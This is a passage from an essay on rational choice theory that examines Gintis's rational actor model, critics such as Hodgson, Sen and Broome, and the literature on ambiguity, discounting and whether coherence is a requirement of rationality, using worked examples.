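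### What Gintis's commentators replied

In *Rationality versus program-based behavior*, a reply to Gintis's 2007 proposal, Hodgson (2007) objects that the model depends on auxiliary assumptions wherever anyone applies it, and that it loses much of its meaning when it has to cover every organism. He does not claim that evidence refutes it. Gintis had already accepted part of this objection in the 2006 version, which says that the model is too general to predict anything specific without additional hypotheses. This weakens his accusation against the critics, because if a prediction about wages or share prices comes mostly from the assumptions economists add to consistency, anyone who tests the prediction has to test those assumptions.

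Other commentators questioned Gintis's reason for expecting people to be consistent. He argues that each action an animal might take leads, on average, to some number of surviving offspring. Numbers can be ranked from highest to lowest, so an animal whose brain evolved to choose the action with the highest number will prefer A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Psychologists replied that natural selection favoured whatever spread genes in the distant past, which may not serve a person's aims today. Evolutionary psychologists added that selection may have given people many rules, each suited to one kind of problem, such as trading favours or choosing a mate. These rules can work well separately and still give conflicting answers.

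Bees may satisfy the axioms better than people do, because a bee never wishes that it wanted something else. This is an especially difficult objection for anyone who judges a mind by how consistent its choices are. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes may, while trying to change, buy a packet on Monday, throw it away on Tuesday and buy another on Wednesday. Her choices have become less consistent because she has started to examine her desires, and many people would call the change an improvement.

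### From choices to policy

These confusions matter for policy because economists advise governments. Economists can prove that, under certain conditions, competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no one can be given something they rank higher without someone else being given something they rank lower. The proof uses people's own rankings, whether or not those rankings rest on sensible beliefs.

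Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong used a bet about a pillow to show how consistent choices can waste money. Suppose one man is 90% sure that a $50 pillow contains feathers, and his friend is 90% sure that it doesn't. They bet $100 and agree to cut the pillow open and split its cost. Each expects to win $80 on average and pay $25 for the pillow, for a gain of $55. Both men are coherent and both want the bet, so it is efficient by their own rankings. But together they will be $50 poorer, whatever the pillow contains. An economist who found that investors choose consistently would not learn from this whether their trades waste money in the same way, or whether the price of a share reflects what the company is worth.

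Addiction raises a similar problem. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of "rational addiction", in which addicts consider future consequences and respond to prices. Addicts do seem to respond to prices. Gintis cites estimates from a survey of almost 50,000 Americans that a 10% rise in price would reduce heroin use by about 17% and cocaine use by about 10%. He thinks that what people choose is often not what is good for them, so he doesn't conclude that addicts know what is good for them and that the state should leave them alone, though the theory's name may suggest it. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that smokers cut down after hearing that a tax would rise, but before it did, as forward-looking people would. But they showed that smokers with poor self-control could do the same, and that a higher tax might then make those smokers better off.

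People make the opposite mistake when they treat any evidence of error as a reason to overrule someone's choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that employers and governments should arrange choices to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". Davis points out that this standard depends on what people would choose if they were better informed. A saver who wrongly believes that her pension will double every five years might well change her plans if she learned the truth, so there is a case for telling her. Her mistake lies in her beliefs, and her choices may never have conflicted with one another.

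An inconsistency provides less guidance. Suppose an employee puts 3% of her pay into a pension when the form suggests 3%, and 6% when it suggests 6%. She has no stable ranking of the two. Blume and Easley warn that when people make systematic errors, judging their welfare from their choices is "at best misleading". But her inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the error. An employer who chooses 6% on her behalf needs to know what she earns, what she owes and how she hopes to live in retirement.

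## If odd choices can be redescribed as consistent, what does the theory rule out?

A defender of the rational actor model could say that the employee who saves whatever rate her pension form suggests has four options instead of two, because saving 3% when the form suggests 3% differs from saving 3% when it suggests 6%, and the same goes for saving 6%. If she likes to follow suggestions, she ranks the two options that follow the form above the two that don't, and her choices fit that ranking.

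Some redescriptions are harmless, such as distinguishing coffee at breakfast from coffee on a hot afternoon. But a theorist who can always add another detail can make any two choices consistent.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who would like the one apple left in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. She picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. There is nothing odd about her behaviour, but it violates the weak axiom, because x and y were available both times and she chose each over the other.

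An economist could restore consistency by distinguishing the last apple from an apple that leaves one for somebody else. The guest then prefers an apple that leaves one for somebody else to no apple, and no apple to the last apple.

Sen draws a more radical conclusion, that judging whether choices are consistent always requires something outside them, such as aims, values or norms. The statements "the basket is empty" and "the basket is not empty" contradict each other, but taking nothing on Friday and an apple on Saturday are not statements. An observer has to know what the guest was trying to do before calling her choices contradictory. They conflict if she wanted as much fruit as possible, but not if she wanted fruit without being rude. Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", and in a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice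 bizarre?*, he argues that it is bizarre.

His argument also works in the other direction. A second guest, who wants to be polite but isn't paying attention, takes an apple from each basket. He satisfies the weak axiom, but by his own standard he was wrong to take the apple from the first basket.

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine, he would have stayed at home. This also breaks the weak axiom, but the reason is what he learns about the house from the second invitation, not manners. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain his choices by separating what he can choose from what he cares about. He prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with it. After the first invitation he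 thinks either kind of house is possible, and after the second he knows there is cocaine. Savage's theory already allows beliefs to change in this way while tastes stay the same, so the redescription requires no change to the theory.

In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and add a list of choices that a norm forbids. The guest's choice must then be at least as good, by her own ranking, as everything else the norm permits. When one apple is left, the norm forbids taking it, so her taking nothing doesn't show how she ranks apples. When two are left, she may take one, which would show that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing. She would still fail this test if she strictly preferred an apple to nothing with two in the basket, but nothing to an apple with three. No stable ranking would explain both choices, because the norm permitted taking an apple each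 time.

However, Bossert and Suzumura's theorems place almost no limits on the list of forbidden choices. An observer who writes the list after watching the guest could forbid everything she didn't take, so any choice the guest made would pass the test. Bossert and Suzumura say they don't recommend arbitrary norms, but someone has to decide which norms are arbitrary.

### When the date is part of the option

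Many people plan to start saving next month, or to give up smoking after the holidays, but change their minds when the time comes. Gintis accepts that people discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, and that critics regard the resulting changes of mind as clearly inconsistent.

Suppose Vera values a payment of A dollars due in D days at A/(1 + D). She can have $100 on day 10 or $120 on day 11.

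| When Vera considers it | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $120 on day 11 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/11, or about 9.09 | 120/12, or 10 | $120 |
| Day 6 | 100/5, or 20 | 120/6, or 20 | neither |
| Day 10 | 100 | 120/2, or 60 | $100 |

If Vera's options are just the two payments, she reverses her preference between them. Gintis proposes describing each option by the reward, the date it arrives and the date the person is considering it. "$100 on day 10, considered on day 0" is then a different option from "$100 on day 10, considered on day 10", and Vera's choices all fit a single ranking of these options.

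Vera can still lose money for nothing. Suppose she starts with a promise of $100 on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a promise of $120 on day 11 if she pays him 50 cents. She accepts because the exchange is worth about 91 cents to her. On day 10, he offers to reverse the exchange if she pays him $20, and she accepts again. She ends up with the $100 she started with, less $20.50. Protection from traders like this one was the best-known reason for wanting people to be consistent, and redescribing Vera's options doesn't provide it.

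The redescription is still useful to an economist because it comes with a formula. Gintis mentions two simple models that roughly fit the evidence, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and Vera's formula is of the first kind. It predicts that if the larger payment were $150, she would switch to the $100 only when it was less than one day away, instead of less than four days. If she switched a week ahead, the formula would be wrong. Without a formula, adding dates to the options predicts nothing, because even a woman who preferred the larger payment on even-numbered days and the smaller one on odd-numbered days would count as consistent.

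### Broome's limit

A person can violate the weak axiom only if the same two options are available to her at least twice. If the description of an option includes the date, the weather and everything else on offer, no option ever recurs. An observer can then assign a utility of 1 to whatever she chose on each occasion and 0 to whatever she rejected. This function fits the choices of someone who decides everything by tossing a coin, and with options described this way, every random chooser in the simulated budget tests would pass.

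The philosopher John Broome raised the problem with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. When someone points out the circle, he says that staying at home to avoid the mountains would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home instead of visiting Rome would not. He therefore has four options, which he ranks in this order:

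1. staying at home when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

Transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer the first option to the third. But nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering is the fourth option, not the first. The other two comparisons that transitivity adds, of the second option with the fourth and the first with the fourth, are impossible for the same reason. So no choice Maurice makes between two options could violate transitivity.

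Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a sensible reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple when another remains, so the guest is consistent. If she had refused the apple because the clock showed an even number of minutes, the rule would count the apple as the same outcome at every minute, and accepting it a minute later would be a real reversal of preference. A variant of the rule lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between any two unless there is a good reason to prefer one.

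Either version can make the axioms testable again, but only after somebody decides which preferences are reasonable. Decision theorists limited themselves to consistency to avoid that question, and it has no agreed answer in some of the cases that matter most. If the fact that a payment is close is a good reason to want it more, Vera is consistent. If it isn't, Gintis has made her consistent by using a distinction that Broome would reject.

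Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this against "moderate Humeans", who agree with Hume that no single preference is irrational but still call some combinations irrational. Broome argues that if moderate Humeans let people distinguish outcomes in any way, they rule out no combination of choices, and if they limit the distinctions, they have to call some single preferences irrational. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that a Humean must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between options a person could actually be asked to choose between.

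James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate view in 1996 by asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed but doesn't mind which alternative he turns down, he is inconsistent. If he does mind, he should be able to say how he would rank the impossible options, including that he would rather stay at home when the alternative is Rome than go mountaineering. Mamou objects that this tests the wrong option for a woman who makes the same circular choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and enjoys Rome, but visiting Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so Rome is the option that comes in two versions for her.

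Dreier could answer by testing every option in this way, which would be tedious but would not defeat his idea. His approach is attractive because it decides the matter by Maurice's own concerns, not by a theorist's opinion of them. But it depends on asking Maurice, so an economist who accepts only choices as evidence can't use it.

Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do something it was never meant to do. On his view, the axioms apply only after someone has written down everything the chooser cares about. Maurice is irrational if his list has three options but not if it has four, and he can't claim that both lists are complete. A separate theory should determine which list is right. This is a fair account of what the theorems assume, but it only moves Broome's problem to that separate theory, and Mamou admits that someone could attack the Humean view again there. Filipović reviews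 the main attempts to solve the problem in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* and finds that each either permits too much or leaves the axioms without a justification. He suggests accepting that requirements such as transitivity do not apply everywhere.

### Hodgson's objection

Economists have the same problem when they try to describe people instead of advising them. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, imagines a diner who prefers steak to fish on one visit and fish to steak on the next. She may be inconsistent, or she may have seen a television report about mad cow disease. Suppose her utility is f(X, E), where X is what she eats and E is everything else about the situation. Some part of E changes between any two visits, so an economist can always attribute the switch to E. The economist can also remove any cycle of preferences by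 treating the option at both ends as two different options, Z₁ and Z₂.

Hodgson concludes that no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise utility. He thinks the claim could still be false, because a person might be maximising nothing, so unlike some critics, he doesn't call it a tautology. But he thinks a model that fits every possible action explains none of them. For example, an economist could say that a chicken crossed the road to maximise its utility, but this wouldn't explain why it crossed.

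He contrasts this with the claim that people maximise the money they can win, which experiments have refuted. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many people turn down small ones. Economists can switch from the refuted claim to the irrefutable one by saying that these people get more utility from refusing.

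Expected utility theory has never required people to maximise average winnings, so one of Hodgson's examples is weaker than he thinks. He says that some people prefer a certain $10 to a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, and that economists need to add a dislike of risk to explain it. But if x dollars are worth √x to someone, the certain $10 is worth about 3.2 and the gamble about 0.6. The theory already permits this choice, so it doesn't have to be adjusted afterwards to fit it.

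Hodgson also asks too much when he says that a test would require E to stay exactly the same. A chemist who repeats an experiment on a different day assumes that the change of day doesn't matter. She could save any theory from a failed test by insisting that such changes do matter. He acknowledges that his argument resembles a general one in the philosophy of science, that nobody can test a single hypothesis without relying on others. Economists have a harder problem than chemists because people care about so many things, but they can still say beforehand which changes they expect to matter.

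### What Gintis's replies secure

Gintis had answered objections of this kind in 2006. His first reply is that the model is meant as a "compact analytical representation" of choices, not an explanation of them. It is a tool, like differential equations, and a good version predicts what people will do when the rewards or the information change. He says good versions are very hard to find, and that nobody yet has an adequate one for how people discount the future or deal with risk.

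A representation's compactness matters a great deal. Vera's formula covers every sum and every date, while the function that gives a 1 to whatever someone took needs a new entry for each occasion. Gintis describes the difficulty of finding compact representations. But he also says that the model suits any organism with transitive preferences "over some, possibly non-obvious, choice space". If any choice space is allowed, every organism qualifies, including the coin tosser.

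Gintis and the sociologist Dirk Helbing later wrote that the model "expresses but does not explain" preferences. Hodgson (2015), in *A Trojan Horse for Sociology?*, agrees but thinks this concedes most of what he wanted. To explain why people punish cheats or keep promises, we need to know what moves them and how they came to be that way, and a utility function shows neither. He also does not accept evolution as evidence for the model, because some utility function would fit whatever behaviour had evolved. The reply therefore defends the model against critics who call it bad psychology, but only by giving up any claim to explain choices.

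The second reply is more useful. Gintis accepts that economists used to have good reason to distrust explanations based on exotic tastes, since anyone could invent a taste to fit any behaviour. He thinks experiments have changed this, and that an economist who adds a preference, belief or constraint to a model must now find evidence that it exists, separate from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

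For example, suppose a player in the ultimatum game refuses $2 out of $10. She may dislike getting less than the other player, or she may resent the other player for making a mean offer. If she dislikes getting less, she should also refuse when a computer picks the same division at random. If she resents the other player, she should accept the computer's division. Gintis cites a 1995 study by Sally Blount in which people might reject an offer from another player but accept the same offer from a computer. This result supports resentment, but it could have supported the other explanation. Similarly, if manners explain why the dinner guest left the last apple, she should take the last one when she is alone in her own kitchen.

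Evidence of this kind can support claims about particular preferences, but not the general claim that everyone is maximising something, because an economist whose first addition fails can always try another. The general claim can be tested only if the economist fixes the list of options before seeing the choices. The experimenters who offered children crisps and juice did this, and most of the 7-year-olds failed the test.

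Economists often fix the list by counting only the goods a person receives. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this allows a shopper to prefer an apple to a banana, but not to care what is left for anyone else, where she is or what else was on offer. Real people care about all these things, so the economists get their utility functions wrong. A richer list avoids some of these errors and can still be tested. If an economist decides beforehand that the number of apples left matters and the day of the week does not, the guest can prove him wrong by leaving the last apple on Friday and taking it on Saturday.

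The economist could treat the employee's pension in the same way. If she follows the form because she thinks an expert chose the figure, she should stop when she learns that a clerk picked it at random. If she keeps saving whatever the form suggests, he could suppose that she dislikes crossing out numbers and look for signs of that on her other forms. If he finds none, the most likely explanation is that she has no settled view about how much to save.

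## Can it be reasonable to break the axioms?

An employee may have good reason to have no settled view about how much to save. The best rate depends on how long she will live and how share prices move over the next forty years, and she knows little about either. Savage's theory still requires her to choose as if she gave every possibility a precise probability. The axioms may demand too much in a case like hers, even though they are too weak to guarantee rational beliefs, since a deluded student can satisfy them.

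### Two coins

Suppose a woman has tossed her own coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. A stranger offers her a second coin, which she has never seen tossed. She can win $100 by correctly calling one toss of either coin, and she prefers to use her own, whichever side she calls. Her preference has the same pattern as Ellsberg's choices, so it violates P2 and no single probability explains it.

Gilboa and colleagues, who take the example from a 1989 article by Schmeidler, do not consider her irrational. She has plenty of evidence that her own coin is fair, but all she knows about the other coin is that she has no reason to expect one side more than the other. If she has to give heads a probability of one half in both cases, the figure does not reflect the difference between knowing a lot and knowing nothing.

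A Bayesian can answer that the difference appears when she learns more. Suppose she began, like Una, by considering every chance of heads equally likely for each coin. If both coins now landed heads three times in a row, her probability for another head would rise to 0.8 for the stranger's coin but only to about 0.501 for her own. This difference has no effect on a bet she makes now on the next toss, but Gilboa and colleagues think her ignorance about the stranger's coin may reasonably affect that bet too.

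Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine someone who sees a poster for a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites" and has to state the probability that all cydophines are abordites. She has never met either word, can't tell whether they belong to chemistry, grammar or algebra, and has nothing like the similarity of a coin's two sides to guide her. She could answer 72.3% without contradicting herself. Gilboa and his coauthors think it would be irrational to pick such a number and insist on it, and more rational to admit that she doesn't know.

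A government may have to decide whether to attack a country that could be building nuclear weapons when its experts disagree about how likely that is. If it should attack at a probability of 90% but not at 20%, an official can hardly defend a war by saying she chose 90% in order to satisfy Savage's axioms.

Completeness is the axiom that forces her to choose a number. The other main axioms can help a person work out what she prefers. If she has a reason to prefer A to B and another to prefer B to C, transitivity gives her a reason to prefer A to C. Completeness only requires her to have a preference and does not help her find one.

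One objection is that the government must either attack or not. Gilboa and colleagues accept this, and conclude that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational. They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. A person can follow that principle by being equally cruel to everyone, so he also needs a principle of kindness, and the two can conflict. For example, he may feel that he should give money to a beggar and treat all equally poor people alike, but he can't afford to give to all of them. Most people accept a compromise in such cases, and Gilboa and colleagues think rational people must sometimes compromise between consistency and having good grounds for their beliefs.

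### Ranges of probability

One way to admit ignorance is to leave gaps in the ranking. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) rebuilt von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without assuming that people can compare every two options. In his version, an option that someone prefers always gets a higher number, but a higher number doesn't show that she prefers it. He corrected two of the theorems in a 1964 note. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001) represents such a ranking by a set of utility functions. A person ranks one lottery at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

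Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an applicant is indifferent between a job as a nurse and a job as a teacher, an extra $10 a year for the nurse should be enough to make her prefer nursing. The extra $10 probably won't settle the matter if she can't compare the two jobs.

When the gaps come from ignorance of the facts, theorists use a set of probabilities instead. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. Suppose an outbreak of the virus would kill 100 unvaccinated babies, and she can say only that the chance of an outbreak is between 20% and 60%. Vaccine A prevents the disease, but its side effects would kill 30 babies. A newer vaccine, B, would kill 15.

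| Policy | Expected deaths if an outbreak has a 20% chance | Expected deaths if it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 20 | 60 |
| Vaccine A | 30 | 30 |
| Vaccine B | 15 | 15 |

Let C be her set of probabilities. Under a rule that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, she ranks f at least as high as g if and only if

Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)) for every P in C.

If only vaccine A is available, the rule leaves her without a preference, because vaccine A is worse than no vaccine if the chance of an outbreak is 20% and better if it is 60%. She then falls back on a default, such as leaving the programme as it is.

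Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989. She works out the lowest expected utility that each act could have,

min Σ P(s)u(f(s)) over all P in C,

and picks the act for which this figure is highest. At worst, vaccine A costs 30 lives and no vaccine costs 60, so she adds vaccine A.

Bewley's rule gives up completeness but keeps P2, while the worst-case rule keeps completeness and gives up P2. Both have other drawbacks. Under Bewley's rule, someone who relies on a default would keep vaccine A if a predecessor had already introduced it, and leave it out otherwise, although the babies face the same risks in both cases. The worst-case rule can be too pessimistic. If the chance of an outbreak were somewhere between 1% and 31%, the official would still use vaccine A, because the worst case is 30 deaths with it and 31 without it, even though leaving it out would be better at nearly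 every probability in that range.

A default protects people from one kind of money pump. If the applicant freely exchanges jobs she can't compare, she might give up the nurse's job for the teacher's, then the teacher's for the nurse's job at $10 less. If she changes jobs only when the new one is definitely better, she can't end up worse off this way.

Critics also complain that 20% and 60% are as arbitrary as any single number. They have a point, but under the worst-case rule the official chooses vaccine A whenever the top of her range is above 30%, so she only has to argue that some figure above 30% is reasonable.

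### Convincing other people

The two rules may be answers to different questions. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that she is wrong. Their model uses the same set of probabilities to define both. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest.

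Vaccine B is better than no vaccine for every chance of an outbreak in the range, so the official can convince anyone who accepts the range. Choosing vaccine A is only subjectively rational. If a critic objects that the chance may be only 20%, the official can answer that it may be 60%.

An official who left vaccine A out could defend herself in much the same way, by citing 20% in reply to 60%. The model rules this out through an axiom called caution. If someone can't show that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain result, she must take the certain result. Many people would accept that as a policy for vaccines, but it is a further assumption that doesn't follow from the idea that nobody can prove the official wrong.

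### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think that people who make Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to see where those choices lead. They work out one of their examples in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Petra, who uses the worst-case rule, can win $10 by betting on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". Her chance of winning the first bet is at least ⅓, since there may be no yellow balls, so she values it at about $3.33. Her chance of winning the second is exactly ⅔, so she values it at about $6.67 and prefers it.

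Suppose a friend draws the ball and offers to tell Petra whether it is yellow before she bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of black could be anything from ⅓ to 1, and the probability of red anything from 0 to ⅔. She would then choose black, because she goes by the worst case. Petra can foresee that if she lets her friend tell her, she will in effect end up with "black or yellow". She now considers that the worse bet, so she would pay up to $3.33 to keep him from telling her.

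Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that Petra dislikes losing control over her later choice, not the information itself. If she could bind herself in advance to bet on red, she wouldn't mind hearing what her friend has to say. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet also restricts her own later choices, and few people call her irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that a smoker can't reason away a craving, whereas Petra could change how she thinks about the urn. Siniscalchi doesn't find this distinction useful if Petra has thought her preferences over and still holds them.

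He explains why Petra is in difficulty, but she would still pay to remain ignorant. She is like the academic who paid the dean $20 to stop making offers. If that payment counts against circular preferences, Petra's should count against her preferences.

She could avoid paying by listening and then keeping to her original plan, but this creates another problem. Suppose she starts with a bet that pays nothing on yellow, and can buy a $10 prize on yellow before her friend speaks. She will then bet on black or red if the ball isn't yellow. If the prize costs $3, her best plan is to buy it and bet on red, which is worth $6.67 − $3, or $3.67, in the worst case. If it costs $4, she does better not to buy it and to bet on black, which is worth $3.33. Once her friend says the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same choice between black and red in both cases. But if she keeps to her plan, she picks red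 if she has spent the $3 and black if she hasn't, so her choice depends on money she can't get back.

Siniscalchi concludes that a theory can have any two of these three features in full: allowing every attitude to unknown odds, making choices depend only on what may still happen, and ensuring that people carry out their plans. Savage's theory has the last two. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, adds that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments do not apply to newer models.

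Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit that people misapply. A stranger who offers a bet on his own coin may know something about it, so it is usually wise to refuse. People carry this suspicion into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. This could explain why the woman prefers her own coin, but not the official's difficulty, because the official has no opponent who might cheat her.

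Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that a dislike of unknown odds isn't a fully rational response to ignorance, but still rejects the single probability. In his example, Blaise is choosing between a secular life and a religious one. If God exists, a religious life is worth 9 and a secular life −10. If not, they are worth −1 and 0. Blaise should choose religion if he thinks God's existence more than 5% likely, and he can't rule that out. But suppose there are 25 faiths, each with its own jealous god, and following the wrong one is worth −11. Blaise has no grounds for choosing one faith over another, so he might as well draw lots. If one of the gods exists, he can then expect (9 − 24 × 11)/25, or −10.2, which is worse than the −10 of a secular life. He would also do worse if there were no god. Blaise decides on a secular life, because choosing any faith would require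 him to think its god more than 5% likely, and if he treats all 25 equally he can give each at most 4%.

If the law permitted only one faith, this argument would not apply, and Blaise might reasonably choose that faith. Nehring accepts that people who reason this way can violate the weak axiom, because what they can justify choosing depends on the alternatives.

### Small worlds

Savage did not expect anyone to apply his postulates to everything at once. Taken literally, the proverb "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life, covering everything that might happen. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People have to isolate smaller problems, which he called small worlds, and leave other decisions until they arise.

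In one of Savage's examples, Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. These are three certain outcomes in a small world, but each is a gamble in a larger one. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. Savage could give no general rule for deciding how much to include, and thought it was a matter of judgment and experience.

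The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that the axioms bind only in small worlds, where people can consider all the possible evidence in advance. On his account, a person in a small world imagines each piece of evidence that might turn up, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Her prior is the result of this process rather than its starting point. Savage did something similar with Allais's lotteries. He made the usual choices, which violated his axioms, then set the prizes out by ticket number and changed one of his answers. In a large world, such as high finance, nobody can imagine all the evidence in advance, so making one's present opinions consistent may only preserve a mistake.

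Gilboa and colleagues distinguish states that come with a problem from states that a theorist has to construct. With Petra's single urn, the state is the colour of the ball. With Ellsberg's two urns, the state must include a colour for each urn, although the player draws from only one and so never learns the full state. The player has four bets to choose from, but Savage's theory requires her to rank 16 acts. A president who decides to go to war is in a similar position, since nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. Gilboa and colleagues find the axioms more compelling when the states are few and come with the problem. Petra's states are of this kind, which makes it harder to defend her for breaking the axioms than to defend the president.

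### Rules that work

If nobody can apply the axioms to a large world, people need another way to judge the methods they use there. Gigerenzer judges a rule by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. One of his favourite rules is to divide money equally among the available funds. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more elaborate methods on seven sets of financial data, and none of the 14 was consistently better. They estimated that with 25 assets, the textbook method of balancing risk and return would need about 250 years of data to outperform equal division.

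The rule can also make an investor inconsistent. If her pension plan offers one share fund and one bond fund, she puts half her money into shares. If the plan adds a second fund that holds the same shares, she puts in two thirds. She could have had either mixture both times, so she has violated the weak axiom. But her inconsistency doesn't contribute to the rule's success, since an investor who decided once to keep half her money in shares would be just as quick and would also be consistent. Hedda's way of packing a bag is better evidence for Gigerenzer, because its inconsistent step improves the result.

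His standard also requires a record of success. An investor can look up how a rule has performed, but a government deciding whether to start a war has few similar cases to learn from.

Even where consistency would help, achieving it may take too much effort. Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, point out that a person with only twenty beliefs would have to check 190 pairs for conflicts, then 1,140 triples, and so on. They think it more reasonable to deal with conflicts as they arise, and expect people to try harder when mistakes would do more harm. They cite a study by Gary Becker and Yona Rubinstein of suicide bombings on Israeli buses. Passengers who bought daily tickets travelled less after an attack, but those with monthly tickets did not. Rizzo and Whitman suggest that regular passengers made more effort to overcome an exaggerated fear, though some of them may have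 had no other way to get to work.

### Reasons to be coherent

Niko Kolodny asked in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) whether people have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose a man believes that today is Monday, that the library always closes on Mondays, and that it is open today. At least one of these beliefs is false, and he can find out which by checking a calendar or ringing the library. Once he follows the evidence, his beliefs will be consistent, and he needs no separate reason to make them so. Kolodny later wrote that it would be strange to count "psychic tidiness" as a final end alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

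Acting coherently can even mean doing something pointless. A man who wants to kill his neighbour, and believes he can do it by sticking pins into a puppet, would act in line with his aims and beliefs by making a puppet. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to make one. Kolodny suggests that coherence seems compelling because someone who believes he has a decisive reason to act will, from his own point of view, seem to have one.

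Alex Worsnip disagrees in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), arguing that coherence is a separate requirement, and that it gives people reasons to rule out certain combinations of attitudes when they deliberate. His view is most plausible when the evidence or the merits leave a choice open. A woman choosing between equally good holidays in Rome and Lisbon may pick either, but she shouldn't book a flight to Rome and a hotel in Lisbon. Kolodny can reply that she has an ordinary reason not to do this, since she would pay for a room she couldn't use.

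The same reply works for circular preferences. The academic has a reason to avoid them because the dean might take his money, and that reason is stronger the more he could lose and the more likely he is to meet such a dean.
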